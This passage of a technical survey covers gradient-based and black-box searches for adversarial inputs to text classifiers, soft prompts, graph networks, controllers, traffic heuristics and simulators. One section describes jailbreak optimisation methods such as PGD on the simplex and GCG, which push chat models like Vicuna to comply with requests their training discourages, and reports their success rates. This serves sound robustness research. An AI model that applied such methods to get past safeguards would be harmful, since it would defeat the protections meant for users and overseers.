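The projection also takes a lot of computation, because it compares each vector with the whole vocabulary. *K-PGD* groups the embeddings into clusters beforehand, compares the vector with the cluster centres, and then searches only the closest few clusters. With 50,000 tokens in 200 equal clusters, searching five of them takes 1,450 comparisons instead of 50,000. In one set of tests on a GPT-2 text classifier, the shortcut raised the attack's success rate from 61.5% to 85.5%. There is no obvious reason for an approximate projection to do better than an exact one. However, the faster version also had a token error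 rate of 18.2%, compared with 7.8% for the exact projection, so it probably succeeded partly by changing more of the text.

### How far optimised vectors are from real tokens

Soft prompts are free vectors placed in a language model's input and optimised for a task. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) compared the soft prompts of six models with the vocabulary. In every model, 84–100% of the vectors were still closer to the token they started from than to any other. But in five of the models, the median cosine similarity to that token was only 0.25–0.34, an angle of 70–76 degrees.

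These two findings are compatible because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A vector can turn a long way from its starting token without getting close to any other token. Nearest-token projection would therefore return most of these vectors to their starting points and undo the optimisation's gains. In one case, 40 updates raised the soft prompt's score from 2%, at its random starting vectors, to 78%.

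Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single vector that changed a model's behaviour on all 50 test problems. When they projected the vector onto the nearest token, the objective typically returned to its level before optimisation. The vector still worked after small changes, but the nearest token was too far away.

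They then tried to widen the tolerance by adding random noise during the optimisation. The search converged even with noise of standard deviation 0.2, ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but projection still removed the effect. Projecting every 300 steps didn't help either, because the objective recovered after each projection and then collapsed by about as much at the next. Neither other distance measures nor reducing the number of dimensions before projecting worked.

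These tests used a single vector, so a tester could have replaced it with each token in the vocabulary in turn. That would have shown whether the projection missed a token that worked or whether no single token worked. The results don't settle this, and they don't show that a longer sequence of tokens would fail.

Free vectors can also express more than tokens. *EmbedGrad* (2025) describes adjustments finer than replacing one token with another, such as a blend of "analyze" and "evaluate". *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that training shapes ordinary embeddings for general prediction, so they carry much less information about any particular task. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys less than 16 bits, while a free vector has thousands of adjustable numbers.

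*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for an input that makes a model answer in German. Twenty free vectors succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts for one model and 28 of 30 for another, far more than 20 real tokens found by a discrete search. The paper attributes this gap to the discrete search, but it's also possible that no sequence of 20 tokens works as well. The translation attack described earlier had a similar gap.

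### Mixing tokens on a simplex

A second relaxation keeps the search closer to the vocabulary. Each row of $X$ may contain any non-negative weights that sum to 1, so every position holds a mixture of real tokens. The set of allowed rows is convex, and its corners are the one-hot vectors.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, made this approach work on language models. Each iteration has four steps:

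1. Take a gradient step on all the weights, using the Adam optimiser.
2. Project each row onto the simplex by the sorting procedure described earlier, which sets many weights to exactly zero.
3. Move each row away from an even mixture, towards a single token.
4. Pick the token with the largest weight at each position, compute the true objective for that text, and save the text if it is the best so far.

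If many iterations pass without an improvement, the search restarts from the best text it has saved. Step 4 matters because the relaxed input may score much better than any real text.

In the three-token example, the relaxed maximum $(0.4, 0.3)$ is a mixture of 0.3 of $a$, 0.4 of $b$ and 0.3 of $c$. The largest weight is on $b$, the right answer, although the nearest-token rule chose $a$. This is partly luck, because if we change 0.7 in the objective to 0.6, the best mixture becomes 0.4 of $a$, 0.35 of $b$ and 0.25 of $c$. The largest weight is then on $a$, which is still the worst token.

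Step 3 measures how mixed a row $p$ is by its Gini index,

$$S(p) = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2,$$

which is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/k$ for an even mixture of $k$ tokens. To bring the index down to a limit $s$, the method moves the row directly away from the even mixture of its $k$ non-zero tokens, until the distance between them is

$$R = \sqrt{1 - s - 1/k}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, the mixture $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$ becomes $(\tfrac16, \tfrac23, \tfrac16)$. The relaxed score falls from 0 to about $-0.19$, and in return the mixture is much closer to $b$. If the move makes a weight negative, another simplex projection follows, so a single pass may not quite reach the limit. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison with $R$ the wrong way round. As printed, it would pull rows towards the even mixture, the opposite of its stated purpose.)

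The entropy limit makes the feasible set non-convex. Any continuous path from one token to another passes through a mixture in which no weight exceeds one half, and every such mixture has a Gini index of at least 0.5. A limit below 0.5 therefore splits the feasible set into separate pieces, one around each token, and short steps can't get from one piece to another. Geisler and colleagues tighten the limit gradually, then vary it in cycles with restarts, which probably gives the search repeated chances to switch to a different token.

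The length of the text can also vary. Each position has a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model attends to it, so optimization can add or remove a token gradually. Clipping the weights to this range is the exact projection.

The main comparison measured how often each method got a chat model to comply with requests that its training discourages. The table shows results for one model, Vicuna, which has seven billion parameters.

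| Method | Success after 60 seconds | Iterations per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the simplex | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG, a search over token swaps | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA, an earlier relaxation | 40% | 29.3 |

Geisler and colleagues report that PGD matched GCG's results up to ten times faster. They averaged the times over 25 prompts run in parallel. Because they tried 128 settings for PGD on this same model, other models are a fairer test of its speed. They also found PGD consistently more efficient on two versions of the model Falcon.

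The simplex itself seems to account for most of the advantage over GBDA. The average loss was 0.092 with neither the entropy limit nor variable length, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were about 0.01, so these differences are too small to show whether either addition helps.

On one example, the projections cut the possible tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10, but the search could still take many iterations to find a better real text.

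A sequence of valid tokens can still be an invalid input. If the search picks "un" followed by "do", the tokenizer may encode the resulting text, "undo", as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same projections, handles this by converting the tokens to text and back.

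### Using the gradient only as a shortlist

A third approach never leaves the set of real texts. It uses the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, then tests the guesses on the true objective. For a swap from token $u$ to token $v$ at position $i$, the guess is

$$\langle E_v - E_u,\ g_i\rangle.$$

The three-token example shows why testing swaps is essential. At $a$, the gradient predicts gains of 14.02 from swapping to $b$ and 13.98 from swapping to $c$. The true gains are 3.92 and 3.88, so the predictions are far too high but in the right order. At $b$, the gradient predicts a gain of 6.18 from swapping back to $a$, which would actually lose 3.92. HotFlip, an early method that makes the swap with the highest predicted gain without checking it, would alternate between the best and worst tokens. A method that computes $J$ for both alternatives would stay at $b$.

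Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then checks a sample of them by running the model. If a tester auditing a product-review classifier may change 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million possible single swaps. In its usual configuration, GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps, and samples 512 of them. It runs the classifier on all 512 and keeps the best. Each iteration therefore takes one gradient and 512 evaluations, so GCG completes few iterations per second.

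The same search has constructive uses. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used GCG to recover a text prompt from a picture. The objective was the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the picture. An image generator given the recovered prompt produced a picture much like the original.

### Fourteen methods with the same computing budget

Papers usually test these methods on different models, with different objectives and running times. Ben-Tov and Sharif put 14 methods into one framework and limited each run to the same amount of computation. They tested how well each method made four chat models likely to give a preset reply, using 15 requests and three random starts for each model. In each of the 180 tasks, they ranked the methods from best to worst objective value.

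| Family | Methods | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps | PAL, MAC, GCG, GASLITE, ARCA, AutoPrompt, HotFlip | PAL about 3, MAC about 3.5, GCG about 4.5; HotFlip last |
| Relaxations | GBDA, PEZ | Near the bottom |
| Gradient-free | RAL, QCG, random search, BEAST, AdvDecoding | RAL about 5; BEAST and AdvDecoding near the bottom |

PAL and MAC are both variants of GCG. PAL changes how the search draws its candidates, and MAC carries part of the previous gradients into the next iteration. A gap of 1.48 ranks is statistically significant, so PAL did better than GCG, but the difference between MAC and GCG is not significant.

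HotFlip and GCG both use the gradient to predict good swaps, but only GCG tests swaps before making them, so HotFlip's last place is good evidence that testing helps. RAL, a version of PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, ranked about two places below PAL, level with GCG. This isn't an exact measure of the gradient's contribution, because RAL also tests fewer candidates per step and skips the gradient computation. Still, the gradient helps less than one might expect from its role in image attacks.

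The ranking of the methods seems fairly robust. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on a different task, getting a passage to appear high in search results, and the methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.94. With a third of the computation, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.98, but with a thirtieth it was only 0.58. BEAST and AdvDecoding do better when computation is limited, because they are designed to stop after choosing each token once.

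The low rankings of the two relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, are weak evidence about relaxation in general. The comparison left out the simplex method of Geisler and colleagues, who had also found GBDA much weaker than their own method. GBDA learns a probability for each token and optimises smoothed random samples. PEZ keeps a free vector but computes its gradient at the nearest token, so small steps can add up before the token changes. The comparison ran both with settings from their original papers, which may not suit current chat models.

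### Flipping edges in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as research papers and the citations that link them. A graph neural network classifies each node using the node's own features and those of its neighbours, so adding or removing a few edges can change the network's predictions. A graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible edges, each either present or absent.

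Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each possible edge a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the attack flips it and 0 if not. They relax each variable to the range $[0, 1]$ and require the sum to be at most a budget $B$. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes the resulting set as a hypercube cut by a plane. It is convex, and the nearest point to $z$ is

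$$P(z)_i = \min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ z_i - \mu\}\},$$

where $\mu$ is zero if clipping alone meets the budget. Otherwise bisection finds the $\mu$ that makes the sum equal $B$. For $z = (1.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1)$ and a budget of one flip, $\mu = 0.55$ and the projection is $(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0)$.

To get back to a real graph, Xu and colleagues treat each $s_i$ as the probability of a flip, draw 20 random graphs, discard those over budget, and keep the one that causes the most errors. The budget holds only on average, so many samples exceed it. If many small probabilities add up to 100 expected flips, about 47% of the samples contain more than 100. The chance that all 20 exceed the budget is about one in three million. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) rules this out by starting with the $B$ largest entries instead of a random sample. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural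 Networks* (2025) uses only the largest entries.

Sampling can lose everything the relaxation appeared to gain. Suppose an attack needs two edge flips to work, the objective is $J = 4s_1s_2$ and the budget is one flip. The relaxed maximum is 1, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, but every graph within the budget scores 0. The average score over all samples is still 1, but only because a quarter of them flip both edges, which scores 4 and exceeds the budget.

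The method still worked well on two citation graphs with a budget of 5% of the existing edges. It raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack reached 25.2%. On Citeseer, it raised the error rate from 28.9% to 36.0%, or to 37.1% with a margin loss, while the greedy attack reached 34.6%. Later work keeps the same structure. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) relaxes individual transactions between accounts, draws several discrete graphs and keeps the most damaging one. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) rounds only at the end, because rounding at every step would erase small updates.

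None of these figures measures how much a better search could find. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searched over discrete flips with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than PRBCD, the best earlier attack, which uses relaxed edges.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that an edge's gradient is misleading because it describes a tiny change in the edge rather than a full flip, and because it treats each flip separately. For example, suppose the score is $J = -s_1 - s_2 + 3s_1s_2$, where $s_i$ is 1 if edge $i$ is flipped and 0 if it is not. Either flip alone lowers the score from 0 to $-1$, but both together raise it to 1. Projected gradient ascent from the original graph never moves, because both slopes there are $-1$. It would find the pair if it started at $(0.5, 0.5)$.

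Their tests on single nodes fit this explanation. PRBCD did better when one flip was enough, and the evolutionary search did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes of one citation graph and the evolutionary search on two. Giving PRBCD more steps or memory made no noticeable difference, so its failures probably weren't due to a lack of computation.

The choice of objective matters at least as much as the search method. On that citation graph, with a budget of 5%, a basic evolutionary search using cross-entropy left accuracy at 78.86%. Using accuracy as the objective instead reduced this to 54.02%, and better mutations reduced it only slightly further, to 52.95%. With cross-entropy, the search wastes flips on making wrong predictions even more wrong. PRBCD already uses a better surrogate than cross-entropy, so this can't explain all of its deficit against the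 evolutionary search. That deficit was also smaller on a graph of computer products, at 4.3 points with a budget of 1% and 1.9 points with a budget of 10%.

### Meaning and grammar

All these methods can return a valid sequence of tokens that means something different from the original or makes no sense. A small enough change to an image almost always keeps its label, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Embeddings often don't reflect this difference, because words that appear in similar contexts, such as "rose" and "fell", often have similar embeddings. No distance between embeddings defines the set of sentences with the same meaning, so projection can't keep the search within that set.

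Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second model to measure how much a paraphrase changes a sentence's meaning. Their example is a classifier that labels financial sentences by sentiment. They treat the paraphrases of a sentence as if they varied continuously with a few coordinates $u$. Near the original sentence, the squared movement in each model's internal representation is a quadratic function of $u$. The worst paraphrase maximises the classifier's squared movement while keeping the second model's within $\eta^2$. The maximum is $\eta^2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest possible ratio of the classifier's squared movement to the second model's. If $\lambda = 9$, a paraphrase that moves the second model's representation by 0.1 can move the classifier's by up to 0.3.

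The feasible set here is a convex ellipsoid, so this problem is as tractable as an image attack. But the approximation is only local, and the best $u$ may not correspond to any sentence. In practice, a tester generates a finite list of paraphrases and tries them all. A paraphrase that changes the prediction demonstrates a failure only if it keeps the original meaning.

Grammar is easier to approximate, because a language model can estimate how likely a text is. A tester can subtract a penalty for unlikely text from the objective, or draw tokens from the language model's predictions, as BEAST and AdvDecoding do. Both methods can still produce ungrammatical sentences.

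*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) also avoids projection by turning logical rules into penalties in the objective. It does this much as CPGD does for tabular records, except that when either of two rules is enough, it multiplies their penalties instead of taking the smaller. The paper reports that, on a classifier of offensive tweets, the tool found adversarial examples more effectively than five tools built for text. The tool accepts an input only when the total penalty is zero, but someone first has to write each rule as a differentiable function. Nobody has such a function for whether two sentences mean the same thing, so a person still has to read the sentences that the search returns.

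Graphs have a milder version of this problem. A budget on the total number of flips may still allow one node to gain several times its original number of edges, which would look odd in a citation network. Some attacks therefore also limit each node's growth, for example to 50%. They enforce this with a repair operator rather than a projection. The operator adds flips one by one in order of score and skips any that would break a limit.

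## Testing simulators, networks and programs

A classifier fails when it gives a single wrong label, but other systems fail over a whole run. For example, a controller may let a pendulum drift until it falls, or a traffic router may deliver much less than its network could carry. Testers can use PGA to search for inputs that cause such failures if they can express the failure as a number with a useful gradient.

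### Starting states from which a controller can't recover

A controller that keeps a pendulum upright can recover from a small push but not from a large one. The starting states from which it recovers form its region of attraction, and an engineer may want the largest ball around the upright position that fits inside this region. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, turn this into a search for a bad input. If $g_T(x)$ is the state $T$ steps after a start at $x$, measured from the upright position, they solve

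$$\max_{\|x\| \le r} \|g_T(x)\|^2.$$

If the search finds a start for which this value exceeds a small tolerance $\delta$, the ball is too large. Bisection on $r$ then gives the largest ball in which the search finds no such start.

PGA suits this problem because the ball is convex, projection onto it is a rescaling, and backpropagation through the $T$ steps gives the gradient when the tester knows the equations. When the controller works from camera images, Havens and colleagues estimate the gradient from simulations. This takes only three simulations per gradient because the pendulum's state has two coordinates, an angle and a speed, even though the controller receives 42,336 colour values at each step. In their experiments, they move straight to the point on the ball's surface in the direction of the gradient, which amounts to a full-length Frank–Wolfe step.

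If the search misses a start from which the system does not recover, it overestimates the safe ball. Havens and colleagues checked this on a system whose region of attraction is a known ellipsoid, with up to 1,000 state variables. The largest case took under four hours on a laptop, whereas the established method of sum-of-squares programming is difficult to use with more than ten variables. The estimated radius tended to be slightly too large. They attribute this to their choice of $\delta$, but missed starts are a likelier cause. In this system, a start 5% beyond the safe radius in the worst direction diverges to infinity after about 1.2 units of time. Each simulation covered 10 units, so such a start would not be counted as a recovery even with a loose tolerance. For a cart balancing a pole, the estimated balls also included some starts from which the controller did not recover.

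### Inputs on which two networks disagree

Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights usually give slightly different outputs. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, search a box of inputs for the one on which two such networks disagree most. They discard networks that disagree strongly with the others, on the theory that good networks tend to agree.

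The gradient searches look for an input $x$ that maximizes the disagreement between two networks, $|N_1(x) - N_2(x)|$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the networks' outputs. They use clipping as the projection. Amir and colleagues compared the searches' results with the largest disagreement, which a verifier calculated for each of 120 pairs of networks. Aurora is a congestion controller, which decides how fast a computer sends data. Cartpole and Mountain Car are standard control tasks.

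| Task | Search | Matched the verifier | Fell short | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | One sign step | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Aurora | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Cartpole | PGD with penalties | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | PGD with penalties | 38 | 35 | 47 |

Cartpole and Mountain Car also require both outputs to have the same sign. The inputs that meet this condition no longer form a box, and no projection onto them is known, so the search used penalties with adjustable weights. The results were much worse, and bad networks survived under all three selection rules that Amir and colleagues tried. On Aurora, when PGD replaced the verifier, a bad network survived under only one of the three rules.

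A better search might have closed some of the gap. As described, each search starts once, from the centre of the box. Because it maximises the absolute difference, it also keeps increasing the difference in favour of whichever network has the higher output there. Searching $N_1 - N_2$ and $N_2 - N_1$ separately, each from several starting points, would remove both weaknesses.

### Measuring the gap to the best possible result

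A high cost doesn't prove that a system has failed, because demand may be so heavy that no system could do better. The tester therefore measures the gap between the system's result and the best possible one. For a system that returns the decision $f(x)$ at cost $c(x, f(x))$, the objective is

$$J(x) = c(x, f(x)) - \Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$, the value function, is the lowest cost that any allowed decision could achieve. Computing $\Phi$ requires solving an optimisation problem for every input.

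Suppose a power grid has two 100-megawatt generators, one producing energy at 10 dollars per megawatt-hour and the other at 50. The cheapest way to meet a demand of $d$ megawatts for an hour is to use the cheaper generator first, so the minimum cost in dollars is $\Phi(d) = 10d$ up to 100 megawatts and $50d - 4000$ above that. When a solver finds this minimum for a given demand, it also returns the dual value, which is the cost of one more megawatt and therefore the slope of $\Phi$ at that demand.

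If the system under test always divides the demand equally, the cost is $30d$. The gap is then $20d$ up to 100 megawatts and $4000 - 20d$ above that. It peaks at 2,000 dollars when $d = 100$ and returns to zero when $d = 200$, because both generators must then run at full power.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, avoid solving a new problem at every step of PGA. They test optimisation proxies, which are neural networks that imitate a slow solver. Before the search, they solve the problem for many inputs $x_i$ and store each optimal value with its dual values $\lambda_i$. They then replace $\Phi$ with the highest of the resulting tangents:

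$$\widehat\Phi(x) = \max_i\ \big\{\Phi(x_i) + \langle \lambda_i,\ x - x_i\rangle\big\}.$$

This works if $\Phi$ is convex, because a convex function lies on or above its tangents. $\Phi$ is convex when the decision problem is convex and the input only shifts its constraint limits linearly, as demand does here. Then $-\Phi$ is concave, so any false peaks in $J$ must come from the proxy.

The approximation never exceeds $\Phi$, so the estimated gap is never too small, but it can be much too large. If the tester had stored only the solution at $d = 60$, the approximation would be $\widehat\Phi(d) = 10d$. The search would then climb to $d = 200$ and estimate a gap of 4,000 dollars where the true gap is zero. Adding the solution at $d = 150$ makes the approximation exact in this example. In general, the tester has to solve the real problem for the input the search returns.

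Chen and colleagues built $\widehat\Phi$ from 50,000 solved cases and tested proxies for power grids with 300 and 1,354 buses. Buses are the points where lines, generators and users connect. Total demand could vary by the percentage in the table, and each local demand by another 5%. The gaps are in dollars.

| Grid and range | PGA's gap | Time (s) | Exact solver's gap | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
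| 300 buses, 1% | 562,348 | 7 | 564,263 | 166 |
| 300 buses, 2% | 572,166 | 37 | 572,464 | 421 |
| 300 buses, 5% | 572,166 | 49 | 651,164 | 10,508 |
| 300 buses, 10% | 572,166 | 41 | 596,983 | Unfinished after 6 hours |
| 300 buses, 20% | 572,166 | 18 | 582,808 | Unfinished after 6 hours |
| 1,354 buses, 1% | 399,441 | 64 | 365,498 | Unfinished after 6 hours |
| 1,354 buses, 10% | 571,253 | 86 | 353,196 | Unfinished after 6 hours |

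PGA came within 0.5% of the true maximum in the two easiest cases and fell 12% short in the third. Its result stayed the same as the range grew from 2% to 20%. Each range contains the smaller ones, so the true maximum for 10% and 20% must be at least 651,164, and both methods missed the true maximum in those cases. On the larger grid, PGA did much better than the unfinished solver, but neither result is close to being proven optimal. For the 10% range, the solver's upper bound on the gap was about 130 million dollars.

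The exact solver uses a reformulation that also works when $\Phi$ is not convex. It maximises $c(x, f(x)) - c(x, y)$ jointly over the input $x$ and all allowed decisions $y$. For a given $x$, this difference is largest when $y$ minimises $c(x, y)$, so the joint maximum is the true worst-case gap and the inner minimisation doesn't have to be solved separately. Chen and colleagues used it on proxies for the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The solver finished in about 11 minutes for 50 items when the capacity and values could vary by 10%, but ran out of time for 80.

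### Heuristics that change course at a threshold

Many networks use hand-written rules, or heuristics, because finding the best solution takes too long. Demand pinning, which Microsoft has used to route traffic between its data centres, sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path, then routes the larger demands optimally.

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) give a five-site example in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. Links from site 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units, and a detour from 1 to 3 through sites 4 and 5 can carry 50. The demands are 100 from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3 and 50 from 1 to 3. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends the demand from 1 to 3 through site 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each of the others. Demand pinning delivers 150 units in total, while the best routing uses the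 detour and delivers 250.

PGA can step over the threshold when it varies the demand $d$ from node 1 to node 3. When $d \le 50$, pinning delivers $200 - d$ and the best routing delivers $200 + d$, so the gap is $2d$. Just above 50, the heuristic no longer pins the demand and the gap drops from 100 to zero. Starting at $d = 30$ with a step size of 4, PGA moves to 38, then 46, then 54. The gap and its slope are both zero there, so PGA can't get back to the worst input at $d = 50$. Saving the best input so far would keep the gap of 92 at $d = 46$.

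Namyar and colleagues' tool, MetaOpt, replaces each inner optimisation with equations and inequalities that hold only at an optimal solution, then gives the whole problem to a solver instead of taking gradient steps. This requires a mathematical model of the heuristic. On a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which pinning delivered less traffic than the best routing, a gap equal to 33.9% of total link capacity. Restricting the search to realistic demands, in which few pairs of sites communicate, reduced the gap by less than 1%. The worst inputs had small demands on long paths, so Namyar and colleagues changed the heuristic to pin a demand only when its shortest path is short, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) had a language model use such inputs to rewrite the heuristic, which reduced its worst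 shortfall on a 196-node network from 46% to 27%.

Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEase*, returned to gradient ascent with a tool that needs only the heuristic's source code and a model of the best possible result. First, a program analyser called KLEE finds an input for each path through the code, such as "pin this demand" or "don't". MetaEase starts a search from each of these inputs. It obtains the two parts of the gradient separately:

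- For the best possible result, it updates a trial solution and its dual values alongside the input, so it never has to solve the full problem at each step.
- For the heuristic, it runs the code on 100 nearby inputs, fits a smooth curve to the results and differentiates the curve.

If a step would change the path through the code, MetaEase instead moves to the sampled input on the current path that lies closest to the gradient's direction. Karimi and colleagues call this a projection, but it doesn't look for the nearest valid point, so it is closer to a repair operator. In the five-site example, this rule would keep $d$ at or below 50.

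For demand pinning, MetaEase found gaps 90% to 100% as large as MetaOpt's on four networks and about 63% as large on a fifth. It also works on systems that MetaOpt can't model, such as DOTE, a neural network that routes traffic. For DOTE, it found a gap of 73.13% of capacity, compared with 71.84% for an earlier tool that Namyar, Schapira and colleagues describe in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*. Random sampling reached 63.02%, so DOTE must perform badly on many inputs.

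### LENS keeps the projection and drops the gradient

A tester who can reach a language model only through a web service has neither its source code nor its gradients. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, which is built for such systems. LENS trains a reinforcement-learning policy to edit a traffic matrix, which lists the demand between each pair of sites. After each edit, LENS projects the matrix onto the allowed set, runs the system and an exact solver on the projected matrix, and rewards the policy with the gap between their results.

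Early edits find the rough shape of a bad input but not its exact values. LENS therefore estimates how much the gap depends on each entry by replacing that entry with random valid values and averaging the resulting gaps. It freezes the entries whose replacement lowers the gap most and continues editing the rest. Without this refinement, reinforcement learning found gaps three to five times smaller.

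The main system tested was LMTE, which uses a language model to divide traffic among paths and had an accuracy above 99.5% on held-out demands. LENS found a demand matrix for which LMTE fell short of the best routing by 57.51% of total link capacity. Every delivered unit uses at least one link, so the best routing can't deliver more than the total capacity. LMTE therefore delivered at least 57.51% less traffic than the best routing would have.

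When Alizadeh and colleagues limited each demand and the total to the highest values in the training data, the gap was about 15%. This was 180% larger than the best result from random search, hill climbing or simulated annealing, which implies that the best result was a gap of about 5.5%. A matrix within these limits can still be atypical, because the training data came from a gravity model, in which the demand between two sites depends on the product of their sizes, and most matrices within the limits don't have this pattern.

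Teal, a router based on a graph neural network rather than a language model, has the same weakness. Its accuracy was also above 99.5%, but LENS found gaps of 64.70% without the limits and 9.4% with them. On a language model that assigns graphics processors to jobs, LENS found a gap of more than 100 units of throughput, while the largest gap in the test set was 4. LENS beat the best black-box baseline by about 120% on Teal and 130% on the job scheduler.

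LENS shows that one requirement for PGA can fail while the others hold. Limits on each demand and on their total define a convex set, a box cut by a plane, and its projection is as easy to compute as the one for relaxed graph edges, but the gradient is missing. LENS can also limit how many pairs of sites communicate, by keeping the largest demands and setting the others to zero. The set defined by this limit isn't convex, and the projection can erase a small new demand before it grows, as it did for changed pixels.

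Alizadeh and colleagues also tested demand pinning on B4, a Google network. LENS eventually matched MetaOpt's gap without a model of the heuristic, though more slowly. Given equal time, LENS found a gap 3.75 times as large as MetaEase's and 7.3 times as large as the best black-box baseline's. In the MetaEase paper's evaluation, however, MetaEase found 100% of MetaOpt's gap on B4. The LENS paper capped each demand at half the average link capacity and allowed four paths per pair of sites, while the MetaEase paper capped demands at twice that average and allowed every path, so the factor of 3.75 may not hold in other settings.

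The tests of LMTE included no gradient attack. Alizadeh and colleagues trained parts of LMTE themselves and had its weights, and much of the path from demands to routing is probably differentiable. A gradient search with stored dual values might have found larger gaps, or found the same gaps faster.

### Contacts, collisions and long simulations

A simulator of a car or robot is differentiable if every step uses differentiable operations. Backpropagation through the whole run then gives the slope of the outcome with respect to the starting conditions. But collisions and contacts can make this slope useless or reverse its sign.

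A collision is a yes-or-no outcome, so using it as the objective creates a plateau. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping after 35 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, there is no collision, and moving the pedestrian one metre closer doesn't change that. The car's final clearance is a better objective because the same move reduces it from 5 metres to 4, which gives the search a direction to follow.

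Contacts can also give a gradient that points the wrong way. Suppose a robot pushes a box $x$ metres towards a target one metre away, at the edge of a table. The error is $1 - x$ up to the edge and 3 if the box falls off. PGA starting at $x = 0.9$ follows the slope of $-1$ back to $x = 0$, where the error is 1, and never reaches the fall.

As with plateaus, averaging gradients over noisy copies doesn't help, and here the average has the wrong sign. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average gradient at $x = 0.9$ is about $-0.84$, while the slope of the average score is about $+6.4$.

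Even a smooth outcome can have a wrong gradient if the simulator handles contacts crudely. For example, suppose a ball starts at height $h$, moves down at one metre per second without gravity, and bounces without losing speed. After one second its height is $1 - h$, so the true slope is $-1$. A simple simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds reverses the velocity at the first step that puts the ball below the floor. A ball that starts at 0.505 ends at 0.485, and one that starts at 0.508 ends at 0.488. The computed slope is $+1$, because the reversal does not depend on how far below the floor the ball is. Starting at 0.515 delays the bounce by one step, and the ball ends at 0.475.

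Shorter time steps make the final height more accurate but leave the computed slope at $+1$. Calculating the moment of impact within the step corrects the slope to $-1$. Comparing two full runs with starting heights 0.1 apart also gives $-1$, because the difference includes the delayed bounces.

Long runs also make the gradient less useful. If a system doubles small differences at every step, the outcome's slope after 30 steps is about a billion. The outcome stays within a limited range, so it must rise and fall over distances of about a billionth, and the gradient doesn't predict the effect of an ascent step of ordinary length. In a stable system, the slope vanishes instead. If the state shrinks by 10% per step, the slope of its squared size shrinks by a factor of more than a billion over 100 steps. Havens and colleagues therefore warn against making $T$ too large, although a short run may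 end before a failure develops.

Driving tests also need valid scenes. Two cars can't occupy the same place, and this constraint alone makes the set of valid scenes non-convex. One car may be 10 metres ahead of another in the same lane or 10 metres behind it, but the average of these two scenes puts both cars in the same spot. Fixing the order of the cars makes this constraint convex. The tester can also search over each car's steering and acceleration, which have simple limits, and let the simulator compute the positions. Every car then moves in a physically possible way, though it may still leave the road. The score should ignore collisions that no driver could have avoided, or the search will make another car ram the one under test.

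Some tests don't differentiate the simulation. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran real congestion controllers on an emulated network while a reinforcement-learning adversary varied the bandwidth within set limits. Bandwidth use fell by 7% and 12% for two controllers that use machine learning, and by 17% to 30% for four hand-written ones. These figures are lower bounds on each controller's worst case, so the difference may be partly because the adversary found the learned controllers harder to exploit. After training on the adversary's conditions, one learned controller, Orca, used 91.66% of the bandwidth under attack, up from 85.49%.

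### How close a program came to another branch

A gradient search can use the values that an ordinary program compares at a branch. For a test such as `if (x > 42)`, the branch distance $x - 42$ varies smoothly with $x$ and measures how far the input is from changing the result. The result alone gives a search less information, because most small changes to $x$ don't affect which branch the program takes. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, can therefore spend a long time without reaching the other branch.

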